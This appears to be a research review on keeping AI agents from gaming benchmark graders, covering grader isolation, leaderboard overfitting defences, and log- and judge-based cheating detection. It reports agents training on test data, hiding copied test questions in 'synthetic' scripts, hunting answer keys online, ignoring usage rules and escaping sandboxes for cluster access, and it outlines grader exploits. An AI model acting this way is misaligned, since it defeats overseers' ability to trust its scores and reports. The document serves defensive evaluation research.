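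These safeguards keep the criteria secret until the agent has stopped. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often attacks on the score succeed, which makes it harder to judge how well the safeguards protect it. That protection depends on a list of things an agent might have changed, and BenchJack's results on a different benchmark show how such a list can fail.

That benchmark, FrontierSWE, has 17 software tasks and runs the grader in the agent's environment. The BenchJack patch added six protective steps before grading, including deleting any reward file the agent had written and finding a trustworthy copy of Python. BenchJack still got full marks on all 17 tasks. In some tasks, grading stopped before the protective steps ran, and the framework accepted a score already in the reward file. In others, the steps relied on a program the agent could replace. The sudo L7 configuration prevents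 the first failure by ignoring reward files. The second could recur wherever the grader depends on something its designer forgot to check. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that FrontierSWE needs a separate container for the grader.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten benchmarks, including MLE-bench and FrontierSWE, using BenchJack, a tool that maps how a benchmark's scoring works, searches for flaws and builds a working exploit to confirm them. It reported 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. BenchJack reads each benchmark's source code and deliberately looks for exploits, so these results show that such exploits are possible but don't measure how often an ordinary agent would use them.

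Wang, Li and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes, two of which directly concern access. In isolation failures, the agent and the grader share an environment or even a process. In the other class, the answers are shipped with the test, and the agent can reach the reference solution on its disk or at a public address. Isolation failures were less common than several other kinds of flaw, but a single one can often expose every task in a benchmark.

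Grading outside the agent's workspace fixes failures to isolate the grader from the agent, but it doesn't help when a benchmark is distributed with its answers. NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, has 5,000 questions, and its public code repository contains all the answers. An agent that can read the repository can copy the answers, wherever the grader runs.

After one round of patches, almost none of the original exploits worked. BenchJack then looked for new exploits, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the flaws in the other benchmarks as design choices to be undone rather than bugs to be patched.

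SWE-bench Pro was one of the four. Its patch closed the network and moved the result-reading program from the container to the host. The number of exploitable tasks fell from 731 to 171, and the remaining 171 were all in Python projects. In those tasks, the agent's code still ran alongside the tests and could change the results they printed before the trusted program on the host read them.

### Attack rates on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks

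BenchJack's patches combined several changes, so they don't show the effect of separation alone. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured that effect on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

They automatically converted the tasks to separate grading. For each task, they ran the reference solution in a disposable workspace and recorded which files changed. They used these files and the paths mentioned in the tests to make an output specification, which lists the files that the runner copies to the grader. The first version was deliberately broad and usually included the whole working directory.

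GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those in the final test, then read the grader's source code and tried to earn full marks without doing the task. When it succeeded, the same model in a second role proposed a patch to the grader, the workspace or the output specification. Each patch had to pass a review, and the patched task had to accept every stored honest solution and remain solvable for a fresh agent. This repair loop ran for up to 15 rounds per task and cost an average of $1.45 per task in model fees.

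Stronger models attacked each version of the tasks. Their prompts told them to cheat, so the results measure how often a determined attacker succeeds, not how often the model would choose to cheat. Another model checked that each successful attack was cheating. In a separate condition, the models tried to solve the tasks honestly. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with three runs per task in each condition.

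| Share of runs by Claude Opus 5 | Original tasks | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks with a list of known techniques | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Successful attacks with the grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Neither separation nor repair had a clear effect on honest work. The percentages correspond to 285, 289 and 279 solved runs out of 306, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

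However, the 102 tasks had all remained solvable after the conversion, so the honest rates exclude any task that separation broke. The same group also tested SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Only 155 of 241 SETA tasks passed the checks after separation. Some of the other 86 may have depended on running processes or system settings that copying doesn't preserve, although a task could also fail for other reasons.

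Repair did reduce honest solutions on SETA. Opus 5's rate rose from 95.3 to 96.3 percent after separation, then fell to 90.3 percent after repair. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 92.5 percent after separation and fell to 84.5 percent after repair. Each figure comes from 465 runs, so these declines are probably not due to chance.

Separating the grader was most effective against known techniques, which mainly replace or intercept programs that the grader uses in a shared container. When Zeng and colleagues ran the full repair loop without separation, 82.0 percent of attacks with known techniques still worked. With separation alone, 18.3 percent worked. Attackers without hints succeeded about equally often against either measure alone, at 33.3 percent for repair and 30.1 percent for separation. These figures favour separation if a designer has time for only one measure.

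Grading outside the workspace barely hindered attackers who had the grader's source code. They could produce outputs that would satisfy the grader's checks without changing it. Even after repair, at least one of three such attacks succeeded on 71.6 percent of the tasks.

For a private benchmark whose grader stays secret, the rates without source code are probably the better guide. A public benchmark is closer to the last row if the agent can find the grader's code online or saw it in training. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because the agent can learn about the grader from repeated scores without reading its code.

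### What the grader accepts

Separating the grader from the workspace protects the grader's files, but the files copied to it from the workspace can still make the grade wrong. One of the 102 tasks was to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The first output specification copied the whole project directory to the grader, including the tests, so the agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The first correction was to accept only the file that needed fixing and use the grader's copy of the regression tests.

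Narrowing the output specification was an important part of the repair loop. When Zeng and colleagues kept the original specification and allowed only the other repairs, attackers who had the source code succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs, compared with 63.1 percent with the full method.

A specification can also be too narrow. In a task to write a command-line image classifier, a proposed repair reduced the handover to the expected output files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A fresh agent then wrote an honest solution that failed in the grading environment because it depended on a helper file the specification left out. The loop rejected the repair and added the file to the specification. Without such checks on patches, Opus 5's honest solution rate after repair was 71.2 percent. A designer who tightens a handover should therefore test it on new solutions as well as old ones.

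Tasks that require running the agent's program are harder to protect. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader must run each program to check its results and measure its speed. Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the timing into a separate process as well. In one task, successive repairs protected the reference answers, checked the output of every timed run and supplied new inputs each time. The last two were necessary because a program could give correct results during the accuracy check and then do less work during the timed runs.

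An agent can exploit a carelessly written grader even when it submits only a table of predictions. Before the patches, MLE-bench's grader caught any error during scoring and returned an empty score, which later code didn't treat as a failure. An agent could therefore avoid failing by submitting a table that passed the format check but crashed the metric. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend checking every output against an expected format and never running text from the agent as code. They also suggest submitting an empty response to every task, since a grader that awards points for one is faulty.

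In the credit-risk task, the grader could require exactly 2,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and fail any other submission. An agent would then have very little room to attack the scoring, and the remaining risk would be that it used leaked labels to make its predictions.

Separate grading also depends on keeping the agent out of the systems that run the grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environments and gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported those environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a related attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers.

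## What repeated scores reveal

Although separate grading keeps `test_labels.csv` out of the workspace, the grader uses those labels to compute every score it returns. One submission gives an agent a single number, but an agent that submits hundreds of times and adjusts its predictions after each score can fit the labels without reading them.

### Adaptive use of a test set

People or programs use a test set adaptively when earlier scores influence what they submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write this as f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}), meaning the t-th classifier can depend on all earlier classifiers and their scores. Adaptive overfitting is the resulting gap between a classifier's score on the reused test set and its accuracy on new data.

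In most machine-learning work, earlier results guide later choices. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent edits one file, keeps only the changes that improve a fixed metric, and continues unattended for hundreds of experiments. Some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score by luck, even though the agent isn't cheating.

Luck matters much less if somebody fixes all the classifiers before seeing any score. For one classifier, the chance that its accuracy on n test cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For k classifiers, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

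ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test cases and 400 classifiers, all the scores are within 2.2 percentage points of their true values with 95 percent confidence. With 40,000 classifiers, the margin is only 2.7 points. The worst error scales roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of classifiers and n is the number of test cases.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a classifier that depends on earlier scores, because those scores carry information about the test cases. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) report in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that when k classifiers are chosen this way and scored on n test cases, the worst error can grow as √(k/n).

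### Four hundred random guesses

Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, half yes and half no, and the agent knows nothing about them. It submits 400 lists of random guesses and receives the accuracy of each. If a list scores below 50 percent, the agent reverses every guess in that list, which turns 49.6 percent into 50.4. It then takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each case. The combined list is right on about 56 percent of the test labels, but the same procedure gives 50 percent on new data.

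The figure of 56 percent follows from the normal approximation:

1. The accuracy of a random list has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is 0.005.
2. On average, a normal variable lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, the average list therefore scores 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.504.
3. Each of the 400 votes on a label is right with probability 0.504. The expected number of right votes is 201.6, with a standard deviation of 10.
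4. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are right. That threshold is 0.16 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it 56.3 percent of the time.

In general, the combined list scores about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When k is much smaller than n, this is close to 0.5 + √(k/n)/π, so the gain over 0.5 grows in proportion to √(k/n), as in the worst case.

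| Submissions | Margin for classifiers fixed in advance | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 40,000 | 2.7 points | 44 points |

The best single list among the 400 would score only about 51.5 percent, so most of the inflation comes from combining lists. The procedure also needs very little adaptivity, because the agent could write all 400 lists in advance and only the final vote depends on the scores.

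For the 2,000 loans in the credit-risk task, an agent starting from random guesses would need only 80 scores to reach 56 percent accuracy. A real agent has less to gain because it starts with a classifier that is already right about 80 percent of the time. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the cases that remain hard to classify. If the classifier does no better than chance on 500 of the loans, applying the same procedure to those 500 would add about three points to the overall score after 80 submissions.

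Two-class problems like this one are the easiest to overfit. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of scores needed to inflate a result by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, raised the score by about 3 percent after 5,000 submissions, even with help from a good model.

### Submission caps and rounded scores

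A cap on submissions limits k directly. By the formula, a cap of about 0.004n scores keeps the majority vote from gaining more than two points. That is 40 scores for 10,000 labels and 8 for the 2,000 loans. An honest agent with eight scores would have to do nearly all its comparisons on its own validation data. A looser cap is reasonable if nobody expects the agent to attack the leaderboard.

A cap on scores has to apply jointly to all agents that share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when participants have several accounts, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, even under Blum and Hardt's mechanism. The same problem arises with parallel copies of an agent that share notes, and with reinforcement learning, in which parameter updates carry information from one episode to the next. A cap of eight scores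 per episode gives little protection if a developer trains the agent for thousands of episodes on the same 2,000 labels, so the developer needs different data for the final evaluation.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that their version of the majority-vote attack still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels. If the grader in the example rounded to whole percentages, about 127 of the 400 random lists would still receive a score other than 50. These are the most informative lists, and a vote among them would be right about 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than a vote among all 400.

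Rounding scores to the nearest five points would hide the differences between random lists, but it would also hide most of the improvements an honest agent makes. A small change in accuracy would still change the reported score if it crossed a rounding boundary.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Stated in terms of accuracy, the grader stores the best score released so far, R, and a step size, η. For each submission:

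1. The grader computes the accuracy a on the test set.
2. If a is greater than R + η, the grader rounds a to the nearest multiple of η, stores the result as the new R and releases it.
3. Otherwise, it returns the old R.

With a suitable step size, R stays within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best classifier submitted so far, with high probability, however the agent chooses its submissions. The guarantee covers only the best classifier, so the agent gets no estimate for the others.

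The proof counts the possible records of what the agent learned in a session. R can rise only about 1/η times, so a full record needs only the positions of those rises and the new values. This limits the number of possible records, and therefore the number of classifiers the agent could ever submit. The argument for classifiers fixed in advance then covers all of them at once.

This guarantee is loose for test sets of ordinary size. For n = 10,000 and the best step size, Blum and Hardt's bound gives a margin of about 16 points after 400 submissions and 18 after 40,000. At 400 submissions, that margin is larger than the 6 points the majority vote gains from plain scores. The bound is more useful at 40,000, where the vote gains 44 points.

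The Ladder did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no step size. It stores which cases the best submission got right and requires a new submission to win by more than one standard error of the difference. Under a majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

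Suppose the new and old classifiers in the credit-risk task differ in correctness on 100 of the 2,000 loans. One standard error of the difference is then half a percentage point, or ten loans, so the new classifier has to get more than ten additional loans right. An agent whose classifier gets only eight more right receives the same reply as an agent that has broken its classifier completely.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an even stricter version with AI agents. The grader returned one bit, indicating whether the agent's model beat the previous best. They allowed at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, counting the first submission as an improvement. The other six improvements can be placed among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation cases, putting such counts into the formula for classifiers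 fixed in advance gives a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 2,000 loans, the margins would be 3.8 and 7.4 points.

On data that neither group had been scored on, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents with full scores. This held for all eight datasets, which included images, text and census records. There were only three runs per condition on each dataset, so the experiments could have missed a small drop in performance. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show in one bit.

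### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts instead from the observation that an agent already has an estimate of its accuracy from its own data. The grader therefore needs to reveal new information only when that estimate is wrong.

In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the grader stores the training set, the held-out set, a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each submitted classifier:

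1. The grader computes the accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, the grader returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, the grader returns the held-out accuracy with fresh noise added, and reduces B by one.
4. Once B reaches zero, the grader stops answering.

When a reply repeats the training accuracy, the agent learns only that its estimate was about right. The noise in the other replies limits how much any one test case can influence what the agent sees. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that count against the budget grows more slowly than n².

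An experiment with 10,000 random attributes and random labels demonstrated the problem with reusing held-out data, and Thresholdout as a remedy. A program picked the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the held-out set, each with 10,000 records, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the reused held-out set was over 63 percent, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate, to within its threshold of four percentage points. When 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, the program still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

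The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the constants in the proof, keeping 400 answers within five points of the truth at 95 percent confidence would take more than six million held-out records, even with a budget of one. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution for a test set of 2,000 loans, but it offers no usable guarantee at that size.

How quickly an honest agent uses up the budget depends on what the grader compares with held-out accuracy. Many modern classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, so training accuracy would be far above held-out accuracy and nearly every question would use some of the budget. The theorem also holds if the first estimate comes from elsewhere, so the grader could use accuracy on the 2,000 validation loans instead. An honest agent would then mostly get its own validation score back, and would use the budget only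 after overfitting the validation set.

### A final split scored once

Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which supplies scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Competitors submit predictions for both parts without knowing which cases are in which. They may overfit the public part, but no private score has influenced their submissions, so a single private score has only the ordinary sampling error.

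The private part makes the final score trustworthy but doesn't improve the search. An agent that fits noise in the public scores can still end up with a poor classifier, and finds this out only at the end. If the designer uses the private part to choose among several finalists, the winner's private score is also slightly inflated. The formula for classifiers fixed in advance limits the size of this inflation.

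| Limit | What the agent receives | What an honest agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Submission cap | A few exact scores | Scores for most of its versions |
| Rounding | Approximate scores for every version | Differences smaller than the rounding unit |
| Ladder | A new score after each clear improvement | Small gains, and how far other versions fell short |
| One-bit Ladder | Whether each version beat the best so far | The size of every gain or loss |
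| Reusable holdout | Its own estimate, or a noisy held-out score | Precision, and all answers once the budget is spent |
| Final split | Full scores on one part of the data | The cases reserved for the final score |

These losses matter less when the agent has plenty of validation data of its own. In the credit-risk task, it can score itself on the 2,000 validation loans any number of times, and the designer can withhold every test score until the end, as MLE-bench does.

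### Kaggle competitions

In practice, people overfit public leaderboards much less than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions. Among the best submissions, any overfitting was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

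The exceptions usually had very small test sets, or public and private parts that came from different sources. One competition with 3,528 submissions had 400 public cases and 100 private ones. In another, the organisers divided brain recordings by person, so a model could do well on the people in one part and badly on those in the other. That gap in scores reflects a difference in the data and could appear without any reuse of the test set.

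Several explanations fit the low rate of overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another reason, that competing models make largely the same predictions. Suppose 100 classifiers are all truly 80 percent accurate. If their errors on the 2,000 test loans were independent, the highest score would overstate true accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points. If, for any two classifiers, one is right and the other wrong on only 100 loans, the overstatement falls to about 0.9 points.

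Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. We can't tell from their data, which come from Kaggle, where the number of submissions is already limited. Unlike an agent rewarded for its public score, Kaggle competitors also have a reason not to fit the public labels, because the private score determines who wins.

### Search by machine-learning agents

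Early results for agents looked worse. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), agents searched for solutions to MLE-bench competitions and submitted the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Much of that gap seems to have come from unreliable scoring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on 30 of the competitions with a fixed split of the labelled data. The agents trained on 80 percent, a separate grader scored them on a hidden 10 percent, and the system used the last 10 percent only to choose the final submission. In the comparison condition, the agents scored themselves on validation splits that changed between attempts.

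| Average percentile among human competitors | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden, fixed splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final submission on the reused 10 percent worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10 percent. That choice kept improving as the search went on, when it should have become worse if the agents had been fitting the reused labels. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code had misled earlier agents, though they expect true overfitting could still appear with more computing power. Their agents outperformed the baselines that trained on all the labelled data, even though 20 percent of it was withheld from the agents' training.

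Bertran and colleagues also found no overfitting from scores alone, in searches of up to several hundred rounds. They then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added false labels to make memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. Because several things changed at once, the difference cannot be attributed to file access alone, but some agents fine-tuned on the validation examples, which they could not have done with only scores.

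The same experiment suggests a check for overfitting. A fresh agent receives the training data and a description of the winning strategy, at most 128 tokens (word fragments) long, and tries to match the validation score. It failed for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only 6 of the other 64. The check works because a short description can convey a good method but not the labels of thousands of cases. It requires at least one more training run.

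Scores alone can still cause severe overfitting when they are based on little data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had results from six models and received only a validation error for each method it tried. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A single hidden model gives only a rough estimate, but the agent had clearly overfitted to the six models it was scored on. Overfitting is milder in hyperparameter search, the automatic tuning of a model's settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds none in about 60 percent of runs, and less of it when each score averages over repeated cross-validation.

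An agent's gains on hidden data may also shrink in use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned their models on data from 2006 and improved on hidden data from the same year, but only a third of the gain remained on data from 2007. Tighter limits on scores would not have revealed this, because the hidden data shared the peculiarities of 2006. The bank could check for this problem by taking its final test loans from a later period than its training loans.

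## Rules checked by logs and judges

Some evaluators leave held-out artifacts within the agent's reach, forbid it to use them, and check afterwards whether it obeyed. This approach is easy to set up and may be the only practical one for some tasks. It protects a score only if the agent follows the rule for the whole episode, or if a detector finds the violation and the evaluator responds sensibly.

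### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that can follow instructions and answer questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work. In each run, an agent gets a small base model, the name of a public benchmark, ten hours on one H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) and unrestricted internet access. It has to find training data, write the training code and hand over a trained model. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, so a full evaluation takes 28 runs.

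The prompt forbids training on the benchmark's test questions or answers, editing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning any model other than the one provided. Nothing blocks the agent's access to the test data, and it can score its model on the benchmark as often as it likes. After the run, a judge agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex reads the code, with instructions to treat unclear overlap with the test data as forbidden. If the judge reports a violation, the run gets the base model's score.

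In an extended round of evaluations, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs, or one run in seven. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Rank and colleagues found four routes by which test material got into the training data:

- Agents downloaded the benchmark and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, ten times, and a comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose.
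- Agents copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated synthetic examples. In one script, Opus 4.6 changed the names of functions but kept their logic and test cases.
- Agents studied which test questions their model got wrong, or how the benchmark marked answers, and wrote training examples to match.
- Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

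An agent could take the last route without knowing it, and a rule against using test data doesn't help when the agent doesn't recognise the data. Something similar happened with BFCL, a function-calling benchmark whose public copy keeps the evaluation data in a subset named "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that this was evaluation data and trained on it.

Agents can also lose track of a rule. The same model had access to an OpenAI account and was told to use it only to run the evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it wasn't allowed to use the account to generate training data. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction had dropped out of its context, the text a model can consider at once. Repeating the rules at intervals might have prevented this.

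The 23 flags include only the cases the judge recognised, and Rank and colleagues give no error rate for the judge. Some of the contaminated scripts had comments that revealed the copying. Without those comments, the same code would be harder for a judge to detect, so the true number could well be higher.

### Honest work that needs the web

Blocking access to held-out data is hard in PostTrainBench because finding training data is part of the agent's task. Hugging Face hosts the base models, many legitimate training sets and the benchmarks. A proxy could block a benchmark's own page, but the designer would also have to find every copy of the benchmark and every dataset that contains parts of it. Closing the network and supplying a fixed collection of datasets would be safer, but PostTrainBench would then no longer test whether the agent can find good data.

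Honest agents also have a use for the test questions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that removed any training example containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, and it needed to know those names to write the filter. The judge's instructions therefore allow agents to view test questions, so a log showing that an agent opened the test set does not by itself prove that the agent cheated.

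Web research benchmarks have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that its questions came from the BrowseComp benchmark and searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two runs in which it succeeded and sixteen in which it failed. An evaluator who recorded only successes would have missed most of these attempts.

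A designer who has to leave the web open could compute the final score on new, unpublished questions of the same kind. Training on the public questions would then raise an agent's score only to the extent that what it learned carried over to the new ones. But someone has to write the new questions and replace them if they leak.

### An instruction to work independently

Software repair makes it easier to measure how well a rule works by itself, because network access can be turned on or off without changing the task. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, after removing later commits from the project history. The runs used either the standard prompt or that prompt plus an instruction to write an original solution. The instruction forbids, among other things, opening the original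 project online, searching installed packages for its code, and recalling the fix from training. It also warns that a solution found with outside help will be discarded.

| Share of runs with an attempt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network open | 60.7% | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| Standard prompt, network closed | 58.7% | 83.3% | 91.0% |
| Added instruction, network open | 14.2% | 9.8% | 13.8% |
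| Added instruction, network closed | 13.7% | 9.4% | 13.2% |

Closing the network hardly changed how often agents tried shortcuts, but it reduced how often they succeeded. With the standard prompt, the share of runs with a successful shortcut fell from 44–79 percent to 24–34 percent. Almost all the remaining successes came from the model's memory of the published code, which no network rule can block.

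The instruction reduced attempts and nearly ended web lookups even with the network open. For the Qwen model, the share of runs that tried to reach the original project online fell from 67.8 percent to zero. On this benchmark, the instruction also had about the same effect on scores as closing the network. Qwen's pass rate fell from 89.6 to 76.9 percent with the instruction, and it fell by the same amount when Ludwig and colleagues closed the network and kept the standard prompt. For the other two models, the instruction and the closed network gave pass rates within about two points of each other.

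The pattern was similar on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks. Attempts fell from 55–89 percent of runs to 1–10 percent. Far fewer attempts had succeeded there before the drop, and pass rates changed little.

These attempt rates are high partly because they include writing code from memory, which Gui counts as honest. The panel that judged the runs consisted of the same three models that did the tasks. To check the panel, two of the researchers read 400 of the Qwen model's runs, 100 from each of the four conditions. They agreed with the panel about attempts in 87.8 percent of those runs.

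The panel probably made the added instruction look more effective than it was. With the network open and the standard prompt, the researchers found attempts in 91 of 100 runs and the panel found them in 96. With the added instruction, the researchers found attempts in 33 runs, all successful, and the panel found 21, of which 10 were successful. The sample favoured tasks on which the verdicts differed between conditions, so these numbers don't describe the whole benchmark. The panel may have missed more under the instruction because agents then relied more on memory, which leaves no command in the log.

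Other prohibitions have been less effective. In the *AuraForge* study, agents retrieved the reference implementation in 16 percent of runs even though the prompt forbade it. Ludwig and colleagues tested their instruction only as a whole, so it isn't clear whether the detailed list or the threat to discard the solution had more effect.

### Opus 4.8 in two experiments

In Gui's sealed environment, nearly every model searched for answers that weren't there, but some searched far more often than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7's only entry on those tasks was the package listing that Gui accepts as sensible.

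Some agents identified the kind of environment they were in. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmarks are often built by copying a project at an old commit, so the fix might still be there. It searched the history, tried the network and scanned the disk, then gave up and wrote its own plan.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and the only evidence against it in 60 runs was the same package listing. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones. That is hard to reconcile with Jain's audit for Cursor, in which the same model found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of runs. If Opus 4.8 had been as likely to look for the fix in each of Gui's runs, the chance of no attempt in 60 would be about 1 in 10²², so the two experiments must have differed in some way.

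Several differences between the two studies might explain their different results. The agents in Jain's audit could edit and run the code, whereas Gui's could only read it and propose a change, so they never saw a repair fail. Jain's tasks came from a public benchmark that a model might recognise, and Gui's came from a private collection. Jain also ran the model at its highest effort setting and found that telling models to keep working without stopping increased the number of attempts.

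The definitions also differ, because Gui exempts routine browsing of the history and so might have allowed some of what Jain's auditor called mining. This difference can't explain the missing web lookups, because Gui counted failed network requests as attempts. The closed network could explain them only if Opus 4.8 inferred that it had no connection and therefore made no requests.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Running Opus 4.8 on Gui's tasks with the network open, and then with editing allowed, would be a good start. Until then, evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's clean record in someone else's setup. They should count attempts in their own setup.

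### Records to keep

Designers need logs to count attempts, and they need them as much when they use barriers as when they rely on rules. If they later discover that a network block never worked, they can tell which scores were affected only from the logs.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Commands, their output and the agent's messages | How the agent arrived at its answer |
| Files opened and reads refused, for every program | Access that the commands don't show |
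| Network requests, both allowed and refused | Lookups and downloads |
| The training data, or a hash of each file | What the model learned from |
| The submitted files and a hash of the grader | What was scored, and by which code |
| The prompt, access rules and version of the disk image | What the agent was allowed to do |

The runner should write these records outside the workspace during the episode, because a judge that sees only the final files can't read a script the agent has deleted. For PostTrainBench, a proxy log of every dataset downloaded would have exposed the direct downloads without anyone interpreting the code.

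Judges shouldn't know whether a run passed, a precaution Jain took. They should also be wary of the agent's comments, since a comment that calls copied test questions "synthetic" may mislead a judge as easily as it misleads a person.

### Judges, held-out tests and edit checks

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: flagging edits to the test files, running extra tests that the agent never saw, and asking a language model to judge the finished code. The edit check missed every run in which the agent hard-coded answers. The other two methods did better but fail in different ways.

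The researchers set aside 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests. Fourteen submissions looked suspicious because they passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The researchers read these and found seven cases of reward hacking and three heuristic solutions, which exploit patterns in the tests without solving the problem in general. The other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. In three runs, Claude Code hard-coded some of the answers but still failed the visible tests, so a filter that checks only passing programs would have missed these cases.

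Hidden tests also cannot detect a leaked fix, because the fix is correct and passes them. They work better for the credit-risk task, where a classifier that has memorised the labels of 2,000 test loans should do noticeably worse on loans that were never in the workspace.

The judges saw the problem and the final program, but not the test cases or the agent's commands. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program. Every judge made mistakes on the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the specification. Across all problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of honest submissions and missed 2 of the 12 confirmed hacks.

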